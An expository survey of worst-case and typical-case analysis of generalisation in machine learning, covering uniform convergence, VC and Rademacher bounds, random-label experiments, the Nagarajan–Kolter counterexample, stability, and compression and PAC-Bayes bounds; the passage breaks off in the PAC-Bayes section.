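# Typical-case and worst-case analysis of generalisation in machine learning

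## What it means to predict the error of a trained model

Generalisation is the ability of a model to perform well on data it was not trained on. A learning algorithm takes a finite sample of examples, such as photographs with their labels, and returns a prediction rule. Learning theory tries to work out mathematically how often that rule will err on examples outside the sample, and it does so in two main ways. Worst-case analysis proves an upper bound on the error that holds even in the least favourable case its assumptions allow. Typical-case analysis starts from a description of the data and calculates the error of an ordinary training run. The worst-case tradition began in Russia in the 1960s and reached computer science in the 1980s. The typical-case tradition comes largely from statistical physics, where researchers have studied learning on artificial data with known properties for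 more than four decades. For the same model, their results can differ by orders of magnitude.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the basic definitions, which typical-case and worst-case analysis share. An unknown probability distribution P generates pairs of an input and a label. The learner receives n pairs drawn independently from P, and P stays the same when the model is used. A loss function scores each prediction. In classification, the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. In regression, it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The average loss on the n training pairs is the *training error*, and the expected loss on a new pair from P is the *test error*, or risk. The *generalisation gap* is the test error minus the training error.

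A small gap means only that the measurable training error is close to the test error, which nobody can compute without knowing P. A model with a small gap can still be poor. For example, a rule that tosses a coin for every label errs about half the time on both the training data and new data.

The gap poses little difficulty for a single rule chosen before the data arrive. With 1,000 examples, the error rate on the sample has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points around the true rate. This argument fails for a learned rule, because the algorithm picks the rule after seeing the sample. If 1,000 rules independently guess the labels of ten examples at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten correctly, but the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. When one does, an algorithm that picks the best fit returns a rule with a training error of zero and a test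 error of one half.

### The order of the quantifiers

Worst-case theory deals with this by controlling every rule at once, which goes by the name of uniform convergence. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, write out a standard version. Fix the source of the data and a small probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m examples, every rule in the class satisfies

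test error − training error ≤ R + √(log(1/δ)/m).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its best-fitting rule can match random labels, on average. Because "with probability 1 − δ" comes before "every rule", the bound holds with that probability for all the rules at once on the same training set, including whichever one the algorithm returns. With the order reversed, the statement would hold for each rule separately, and the thousand guessers show how weak that guarantee is for a rule chosen using the data. Covering all the rules at once makes the bound looser. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a bound can be valid and still numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

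R still depends on how the inputs are distributed. A coarser measure, the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), does not, so a guarantee based on it also holds for every data distribution. This is the setting of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) states the central PAC result for problems in which some rule in the class makes essentially no errors: the best algorithm's expected error on its worst-case distribution is of the order of the VC dimension divided by n.

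Bousquet and colleagues also explain that the worst distribution can change with n. Suppose a rare kind of input turns up with probability p, and the learner gets that kind wrong until it has seen one instance. Its expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 100 the worst p is about 0.01, which gives an error of 0.0037. At n = 1,000 the error for that p is less than one in a million, and the worst p is now about 0.001, with an error of 0.00037. For each source of data the error falls exponentially with n, while the worst case over sources falls only like 1/n. They remark that to observe the 1/n curve in an experiment, one would have to train on many data sources and keep only the worst result at each n.

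Their alternative, universal learning, keeps "for every distribution" but allows the constants in the rate to depend on the distribution. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which applies the idea to sellers who learn from data on what buyers will pay, describes this as a change in the order of the quantifiers. Some classes that no algorithm can learn in the PAC sense have exponentially fast universal rates.

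An average-case estimate applies to a single data distribution and a single learning method. It averages the test error over all the training sets that the distribution could produce. This predicts a value for the error, whereas a bound gives only an upper limit. The analyst has to specify the distribution, or enough facts about it, to calculate the average.

The average test error over training sets can mislead if a few unusual ones dominate it. A property is *typical* when it holds for nearly every training set. The average describes the typical case when the test error concentrates, meaning that it is close to its mean with high probability.

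### Rate and constant factor in least squares

In a linear regression example, each input has d = 100 independent standard Gaussian features, and the label is a fixed weighted sum of them plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 1. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on n training examples. The noise is unpredictable, so even the true weights have a test error of 1. The *excess error* is the amount by which a model's test error exceeds 1.

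The average excess error has an exact formula, and *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the short proof in full. Let X be the n × d table of training inputs. For given inputs, the errors in the estimated weights are Gaussian with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and the excess error is the sum of the diagonal entries of that matrix. Over random inputs, XᵀX follows the Wishart distribution, and its inverse has mean I/(n − d − 1), where I is the d × d identity matrix. The diagonal of I sums to d, so the average excess error is σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided that n exceeds d + 1.

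| n | Average training error | Rate alone, d/n | Exact average excess error, d/(n − d − 1) | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 11.1 | 12.1 |

The d/n column is exact when a model is tested at its training inputs with fresh noise in the labels. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish this from testing at new inputs. At the training inputs, the excess error of least squares is σ²d/n and the gap between test and training error is 2σ²d/n, so the average training error is σ²(1 − d/n). The excess error is larger at new inputs because a random sample covers some directions of the input space thinly, and the model's weights are poor there. With a single feature, the excess error would be σ²/n if the squared inputs summed to exactly n. But their sum is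 random with mean n, and the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average, so the excess error here is σ²/(n − 2).

In an error of 3d/n, the *rate* is d/n and the *constant factor* is 3. The rate describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, which is enough for many purposes. In the table, the true error differs from the rate by a factor of 1.11 at ten examples per feature, 2.02 at two, and 12.2 at n = 110. If n and d grow together, with two examples per feature throughout, the factor approaches 2 instead of disappearing.

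Upper bounds with the right rate can be off by far more. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) first proves a bound for any input distribution that does not put too much weight near a hyperplane. The bound is proportional to σ²d/n, the best possible rate, but its constant is about 132,000 even for Gaussian features. At n = 1,000 the bound is near 13,000, while the true value is 0.11. He then adds a mild condition on the size of the inputs and proves a bound whose leading constant is 1, so bounds in general need not be this loose.

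Mourtada also shows that one result can combine an average over training sets with a worst case over true weights. When the input distribution and noise level are fixed and the true weights can be anything, no method has a smaller worst-case average excess error than least squares. For Gaussian inputs, that error is again σ²d/(n − d − 1). If the worst case is also taken over input distributions, it becomes infinite. If an input can fall exactly on a hyperplane with positive probability, all n training inputs may lie there. The sample then carries no information about the weight in the remaining direction, and that weight can be arbitrarily large. Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest kind, because no input distribution brings the worst-case average below σ²d/(n − d + 1), which is 9.1 at n = 110.

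In this example, the average test error can also differ from the typical one. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) shows that the average is infinite when the number of features is within one of the number of examples. With 100 features and 101 examples, for instance, any training run gives a finite test error, but the mean over runs is infinite. The paper also proves that, away from that point, the test error of a single run stays near the formula when the problem is large.

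### Kernels, eigenmodes and wide networks

Modern models usually have more adjustable weights than training examples. Least squares then has infinitely many perfect fits and needs a way to choose among them. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty, the ridge, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so larger weights are favoured only if they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty.

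*Kernel ridge regression* is ridge regression on a set of features fixed before training, such as all the powers and products of the raw inputs. The set can be infinite because the predictions depend on the features only through the *kernel*, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their corresponding features and summing the products. The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs.

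Given a data distribution, any such kernel splits into independent pieces:

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

The functions φ₁, φ₂, … are the *eigenmodes*. They have unit size and are uncorrelated under the distribution, and any function the kernel can learn is a combination of them. Each has an *eigenvalue* λ. One unit of an eigenmode in the prediction incurs a penalty proportional to 1/λ, so modes with large eigenvalues are penalised less and the regression learns them from few examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting curves with Legendre polynomials, one of each degree. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the polynomial of degree k has an eigenvalue of 1/(2k + 1), so a component of degree 10 incurs 21 times the penalty of a constant of the same size. The regression explains the data with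 low degrees as far as it can and uses high degrees for the rest. For general kernels, *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed formula for the average test error in terms of the eigenvalues, the make-up of the target function, the noise, the ridge and n.

Some neural networks behave as kernel regression, so this analysis applies to them too. Close to the starting weights, the change in a network's output is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to it. In that approximation the sensitivities act as fixed features, and training is linear regression on them. The corresponding kernel is the *neural tangent kernel*. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that, as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, this kernel converges to an explicit limit and stays constant during training. Each weight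 has to move only a negligible distance, because the many small movements add up to a large change in the output. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a fully trained and sufficiently wide network of a standard type makes the same predictions as regression with this kernel.

Whether a wide network ends up in this "lazy" regime depends on its initial scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small experiment, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to copy one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, its weights hardly move, although the loss falls. With a factor of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target units. This second outcome is *feature learning*, in which the network changes its internal representation during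 training, as a fixed kernel cannot. Networks that learn features can need far fewer examples than kernel theory predicts, because they find the structure in the target. The lazy regime is also relevant in practice, since there is some evidence that fine-tuning of language models takes place close to it.

### Three positions

One position is that predictions of a large model's error on real data should rest on guarantees that hold over a whole class of rules. Nobody knows the true distribution, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) defends requiring success on arbitrary distributions because this assumes the least about the environment.

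Another approach keeps the guarantee but lets it depend on the trained model. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reports that bounds over all possible weights of a deep network are vacuous, guaranteeing only something trivial such as an error rate below 140%. Recent work has obtained informative bounds by considering only the weights that the training algorithm visits.

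Some researchers would rather predict a model's average error accurately than prove a rigorous bound on its worst-case error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues take this view, and they want theory to be judged by experiment, as it is in physics.

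## The case for guarantees that hold in the worst case

A worst-case guarantee is useful because people who train a model on real data seldom know the distribution behind it. Suppose a bound limits the generalisation gap to 3 percentage points with 95% probability, and the training error is 5%. Then the test error is at most 8%, whatever the distribution, unless the sample was among the 5% for which the bound fails. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that with such a guarantee, someone who picks an unsuitable class of rules will probably notice, because the training error will be high.

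The theory behind these guarantees also determines exactly which classes of rules an algorithm can learn when it knows nothing about the source of the data. Typical-case analysis has no equivalent result.

### From one rule to a whole class

The simplest guarantee covers a class of M rules. For a single rule chosen in advance, the training error is an average of n independent values, each 0 or 1, and the mean of each value is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

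P(|training error − test error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The second ingredient is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each of the M rules has one bad event, in which its training error is off by ε or more. The probability that any of them happens is therefore at most 2M·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

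|test error − training error| ≤ √((ln(2M) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 percentage points for one rule, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly with the size of the class because M enters only through its logarithm. For the thousand random guessers and their ten examples, the bound is 73 percentage points, which is consistent with the lucky guesser's gap of 50 points.

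The bound improves if some rule in the class is always right and the algorithm returns a rule with no training errors. A rule with a test error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The same union bound limits the test error to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. For a thousand rules and 1,000 examples, this limit is about 1%.

The union bound makes both versions looser, because it is exact only when the bad events never occur together. If two rules agree on nearly every input, their bad events occur on mostly the same samples, but the union bound counts those samples twice.

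### What an algorithm can learn

A class with even one real-valued weight usually contains infinitely many rules, so ln M is infinite and gives no useful bound. We can count labellings instead of rules. Suppose we draw a second sample of n examples from the same source. If a rule's training error is far from its test error, it is probably also far from the rule's error on the second sample. This comparison involves only 2n points, and two rules that label those points identically have the same errors on both samples. The number of different labellings the class can produce on 2n points therefore replaces M.

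The VC dimension k controls that number. Up to k points, a class may produce all the possible labellings. Beyond k, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it to the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" for i from 0 to k. Straight lines in the plane can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four, so k = 3. On 100 points they produce at most 166,751 labellings out of about 10³⁰. The resulting bound on the gap, for some universal constant C, is

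√(C(k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The VC dimension need not equal the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of rules that output the sign of sin(ax). They have one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

A class is learnable in the PAC sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Zhao credits this theorem to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. The bound above shows that a finite dimension is sufficient. To see why it is necessary, suppose the class can label some set of 2n points in every way, the source draws inputs uniformly from this set, and coin tosses fix the labels in advance. After n examples, the learner has not seen at least half of the points and can only guess their labels, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average. If the VC dimension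 is infinite, such a set exists for every n, so no amount of data can guarantee an expected error below 1/4.

A similar construction gives a lower bound when k is finite. The source has k − 1 rare inputs, each with probability 1/n, and one common input with the remaining probability. The learner misses a given rare input with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 0.37, and in that case errs on it half the time. Its expected error is about 0.18(k − 1)/n. This matches the k/n rate that Bousquet and colleagues state for the best algorithm, so no algorithm or proof will improve the rate for the worst source, though the constant remains open.

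Rademacher complexity makes the analysis depend on the actual inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For a class of rules h that output +1 or −1, it is the average, over random signs s₁, …, sₙ, of the largest value that (1/n)·Σ sᵢh(xᵢ) takes over the class. It is 0 for a single rule and 1 for a class that can match every labelling of the n inputs. For linear rules whose weight vector has length at most W, it leads to a bound of the order of W/(γ√n), where γ is the margin by which the rule gets its training examples right. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so it can be useful even for a linear rule with millions of features if the weight vector is short.

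Sterkenburg and colleagues explain how these theorems also justify a preference for simplicity. *Structural risk minimisation* takes a sequence of j classes, each richer than the last, and bounds the gap for each with failure probability δ/j. It then chooses the rule with the smallest sum of training error and gap bound. It therefore chooses a rule from a richer class only if the reduction in training error exceeds the increase in the gap bound. This gives Occam's razor a proof within the method's domain.

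### A million weights and 50,000 images

The finite-class bound applies to any neural network that a computer can store. A network with one million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so ln M is about 22.2 million. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. The bound on the gap is

√(22.2 million / 100,000) ≈ 14.9.

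The bound is vacuous because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. It would take 11 million images to bring the bound down to 1, and 1.1 billion to bring it down to 0.1. Even with one-bit weights, the bound would be 2.6. VC theory does not help either. For a fixed architecture of units that output only a sign, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most the order of p log p, where p is the number of weights. The resulting bound is informative only when the examples outnumber the weights.

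None of this proves the bound is wrong for networks. The class does contain networks that fit the training images and fail on new ones. But it was still possible that ordinary training on natural images could never reach them, in which case a smaller class would have given a better bound.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training each network twice on the same images, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Random guessing is right 10% of the time.

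| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

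Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the researchers had shuffled or replaced with Gaussian noise. When the researchers randomised only a fraction of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily as that fraction grew. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

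These results rule out a family of explanations. Any bound that depends only on the images, the network and the training method has the same value in both runs. The gap in the random-label run is 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least 0.9, which makes it useless for the true-label run, where Inception's gap was 14 points. Rademacher complexity belongs to this family, and for these networks it must be close to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, about 102,000 weights are enough.

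Explicit regularisation made less difference than the classical theory suggests. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet did not. With the true labels, the networks generalised almost as well without weight decay as with it.

A common response is that, among the many networks that fit the data, training finds a simple one. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on a kernel method, where "simple" has a precise meaning because the method returns the perfect fit with the smallest norm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues see a difficulty in principle. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models to the generalisation gap,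 while the newer explanations refer to the simplicity of a single trained model, often without a theorem that connects it to the gap. Explaining generalisation by simplicity then relies on an unstated assumption about the data.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Many researchers tried to supply the missing theorem. They restricted the class to networks with weights like those that training finds, and proved uniform convergence for that class. Their bounds grew with measures of the weights' size instead of the number of weights, and shrank as 1/√n.

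Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these bounds change as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, one example at a time. To make runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a margin of 10, meaning that the right class scored at least 10 above the next best. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43. The distance between the trained weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) grew in proportion to n. Two leading bounds that contain these quantities grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of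 2.7 but increases the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

A numerically loose bound can still be a good guide to what helps, and its rate often is. But the newer bounds can move in the wrong direction, growing as the number of training examples n increases, whereas the older bounds based on counting weights at least fall like 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the newer bounds behave better when training uses larger batches, so the growth is not universal.

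### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that in some cases no measure of size can solve the problem. Their main example is a linear classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a short signal part, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n and n is the number of training examples. It also has a noise part with D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n, so its squared length is close to 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which adds y times the input for each training example. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

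For a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The new noise vector is nearly at right angles to the noise weights and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, this is about 1, and the classifier misclassifies about four new inputs in 100,000. For a training input, its own noise is part of the weights and contributes another 32y, for a total of about 36y, so the training error is zero.

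If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set, the signal still contributes 4y but the noise contributes −32y. The total is about −28y, so the classifier gets every example in this mirror-image set wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirror image is exactly as likely as the original to be drawn as the training set.

Nagarajan and Kolter then consider the tightest uniform convergence bound possible here. It may ignore a fraction δ of possible training sets. On each remaining set, it must hold at once for every classifier that training produces from any of the remaining sets. If δ is at most 1/4, the ignored sets and their mirror images together have a probability of at most one half. So the bound covers some training set S together with its mirror image S′, and S can be one for which the classifier behaves as described above. The classifier trained on S has a test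 error close to 0 but an error of 1 on S′. Any two-sided bound must therefore be close to 1, even though every classifier it covers has a tiny test error.

The failure comes from the order of the quantifiers, because the bound must also hold for classifiers learned from other training sets. Each classifier is badly wrong in a few regions of the input space, which depend on its training set. New data almost never fall in these regions. No single choice of training sets to ignore removes the bad regions of all the classifiers.

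Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n rose from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified the whole new set, although that set has the same distribution as the training data. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions near the training points. Their evidence comes from two constructed problems and an infinitely wide network, not from networks trained on photographs or text.

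### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

The result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. A user needs only an assurance that the test error is not much above the training error. In the linear example, the error on the mirror-image set is far above the test error, which would not violate a one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they know of no existing technique that is purely one-sided, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one direction, fail in their examples. One can prove a one-sided bound for the linear classifier by showing directly that all the rules have a small test error, but that calculation uses the distribution and makes uniform convergence unnecessary.

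Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the method but apply it to a different model. They introduce a surrogate Q, a model that behaves like the trained model h but retains less detail about the training data, and split the average gap into three parts:

gap of h = [test error of h − test error of Q] + [test error of Q − training error of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of h].

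Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. Their version of the counterexample uses inputs of 2d random bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are 1. The algorithm classifies everything correctly except the opposites of its training inputs, in which every bit is reversed. With n training examples, its test error is at most n/2^(2d), but the two-sided uniform bound is almost 1, because the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the training set. To form the surrogate, they randomise the first k bits of each training input and average the results. The surrogate has the same average test error as the original and is rarely wrong on the opposites. With 100 bits and 50,000 examples, randomising 30 bits gives a bound on the average gap of about 0.0006.

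This shows that uniform convergence can be part of a proof even when it fails for the trained model itself. Negrea and colleagues use the same approach for linear regression with more features than examples, where their surrogate is the fit to the training data without the label noise. Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error caused by a missing hypothesis, and the corrected theorem needs the same conditions as an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett and colleagues and gives essentially the same bound. The reply also lacks the main attraction of worst-case theory, because an analyst has to know where the noise is, or which bits to randomise, to build the surrogate and bound the other two parts, and nobody has that information for a network trained on photographs.

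The negative theorem also does not cover networks trained with explicit regularisation, and many networks in use are trained with weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent runs with weight decay or a similar penalty, but they set this case aside because networks generalise without one. The theorem gives no positive bound for regularised networks either, and Inception can memorise random labels even with weight decay, which suggests that a mild penalty does not shrink the function class enough.

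In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) first derives tighter uniform convergence bounds and then shows their limits. He ends with a technique that estimates the test error precisely from unlabelled data, without using uniform convergence.

### Guarantees for the algorithm

Some researchers have shifted their analysis from the class of rules to the training algorithm. An algorithm is *stable* if replacing one training example changes the loss of the resulting model only slightly. Zhao proves that the expected generalisation gap equals the average reduction in loss on an example when that example replaces another in the training set. This identity compares only models trained on samples that differ in one example.

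Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, accept Nagarajan and Kolter's argument and use stability to explain the random-label experiment. Gradient descent moves the weights by the average of the examples' gradients. If the gradients of many examples point the same way, the average is strong in that direction, and no single example matters much. They illustrate this with four training examples and six features. In the "real" data set, five of the features are each relevant to at most one training example, and the sixth agrees with the label in all four. The average gradient is four times as strong for the shared feature, so gradient descent relies mainly on it and generalises. In the "random" data set, the sixth feature is always zero, and the same algorithm memorises. The explanation covers both cases because it depends on the data, and they note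 that no guarantee of stability can hold for every data set.

Recent worst-case bounds for trained networks combine stability with a much smaller class. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, take the worst case over the weights that one training run passes through. Earlier bounds of this kind contained the mutual information between the data and the path of the weights, which nobody can compute in general and which can be infinite. Tuci and colleagues replace it with a stability parameter β, which measures how much the path changes when one training example changes. For any J that divides n, they show that

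expected largest gap on the path ≤ 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the path on J new examples) + 2Jβ.

The complexity term falls roughly like 1/√J, while the stability term grows with J. The two balance when J is near β^(−2/3), which gives a bound of order β^(1/3) times a term for the geometry of the path. If β is of order 1/n, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2).

This is useful only if β is small. For smooth convex losses, the guaranteed value of β after T steps is of order T²/n, which for 50,000 examples exceeds 1 after about 220 steps, ignoring constants. Neural networks have non-convex losses and usually train for far longer. Tuci and colleagues estimate β numerically and find that it falls as n grows. Their bound can be evaluated for a real training run, but it uses an estimate of β where a full guarantee would need a proven value. It also limits the average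 over training sets, so it does not by itself hold "with probability 1 − δ", as the finite-class bound does.

### Fixing the source before the sample grows

All these replies narrow the set of rules. The universal learning framework of Bousquet and colleagues instead relaxes the guarantee across sources. A class is universally learnable at rate R(n) if a single algorithm has expected error at most C·R(cn) on every source, where the constants C and c may depend on the source.

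If a finite class contains a rule that is perfect on a fixed source, an algorithm that returns a rule with no training errors has an expected error that falls exponentially with the number of training examples, n. Let M be the number of rules in the class and ε the smallest test error among the imperfect ones. The algorithm can return an imperfect rule only if one gets all n examples right, which has probability at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ.

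Bousquet and colleagues prove that, for any class with at least three rules, the best universal rate is exponential, the best universal rate is 1/n, or the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. In the last case, the error still goes to zero for every source, but for any algorithm and any rate, however slow, there is a source on which the error falls more slowly than that rate. This is true of the class of all measurable functions, so an algorithm can learn it eventually, but with no guaranteed rate.

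Classes with the same VC dimension can have different learning rates. Consider rules that output 1 when a number is at or above a threshold, and 0 below it. Their VC dimension is 1 whether the inputs and thresholds are real numbers or positive whole numbers. Now suppose someone asks for labels one at a time, always choosing an input for which both answers are still possible. With real numbers this can go on for ever, because there is always another point between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. With whole numbers, once the input 50 is labelled 1, at most 50 thresholds remain and the questions run out. Bousquet and colleagues prove that a class has an exponential rate exactly when there is no endless tree of such questions, branching on each answer. The whole-number thresholds therefore have an exponential rate and the real ones a rate of 1/n. A second kind of infinite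 tree separates the classes with a 1/n rate from those with arbitrarily slow rates.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves the same three-way division for problems with any fixed number of labels. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) studies algorithms that return a rule with the fewest training errors, and finds that the only possible rates are the three above and log(n)/n. All three papers prove these rates for the case where the class contains rules with essentially no error.

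Universal rates describe the shape of a real learning curve better than the PAC rate does, but they give no numerical bound for a given sample because their constants depend on the source, which the learner does not know. With 1,000 rules and a source for which ε = 0.01, the expression M(1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.04 at 1,000 examples and two in a million at 2,000. For a source with ε = 0.001, it is 368 at 1,000 examples and falls to 0.045 only at 10,000. Both sources satisfy the same theorem with the same exponential rate. The finite-class bound of about 1% at 1,000 examples is much cruder, but it holds for both.

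## Guarantees that use the trained model

The finite-class bound treats all M rules alike, so it gives the same value for a network that has memorised its training data and for one that has found a simple pattern. Older results in learning theory avoid this by letting the bound depend on the trained model. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that these results already explain deep learning, and that the discovery that networks can fit random labels did not require rethinking generalisation. In his view, a very large class does no harm if the learner prefers simple rules within it. The bound should then grow with the complexity of the solution found, not with the size of the class.

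Wilson illustrates the idea with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree 15 can fit noise in a small sample, and the textbook remedy is a lower degree. He keeps the high degree and adds a penalty on each coefficient that increases with its power of x. Like the kernel regression with Legendre polynomials, the fit then uses high powers only for what the low ones cannot fit. Wilson calls this kind of preference a *soft inductive bias*. On three target functions and a range of sample sizes, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as an unpenalised quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise perfectly, the behaviour that seemed so strange in neural networks.

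### The description-length bound

The derivation changes one step of the finite-class argument. There, each of the M rules received an equal share, δ/M, of the permitted failure probability, but the shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, we can give each rule h a share δP(h), where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the test error of a single rule exceeds its training error by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δP(h) gives each rule its own ε. The shares still add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

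test error − training error ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The function P is called the *prior*, but it need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the world. The bound holds for any prior chosen independently of the training data, though a bad choice makes it loose.

A convenient prior comes from data compression. Fix a code that represents every model as a string of bits, in such a way that no string is the beginning of another. The probability that a series of coin tosses starts with a particular string of K bits is 2^(−K), and it cannot start with two different strings of the code. The values 2^(−K) therefore add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality, and we can use them as the prior. For a model that takes K bits to describe, the bound becomes

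test error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Wilson's recipe for computing the bound is to train a model by any method, measure its training error, compress the model to a file, and insert the file size into the bound, plus a few bits that record the file's length. For 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the gap between training and expected error is at most 10 percentage points if the model fits into about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes.

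A model that fits random labels needs a much longer file. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, and each needs its own model, so for nearly all of them the file must have about 166,000 bits. The bound is then at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a model that has learned nothing. The same network trained on the true labels may compress much further, so this bound can differ between the two runs of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, whereas Rademacher complexity is the same for both. The bound also supplies the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing from many explanations based on simplicity, because it connects one trained model's simplicity to its gap.

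### Randomised models

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from a single model to a probability distribution Q over models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

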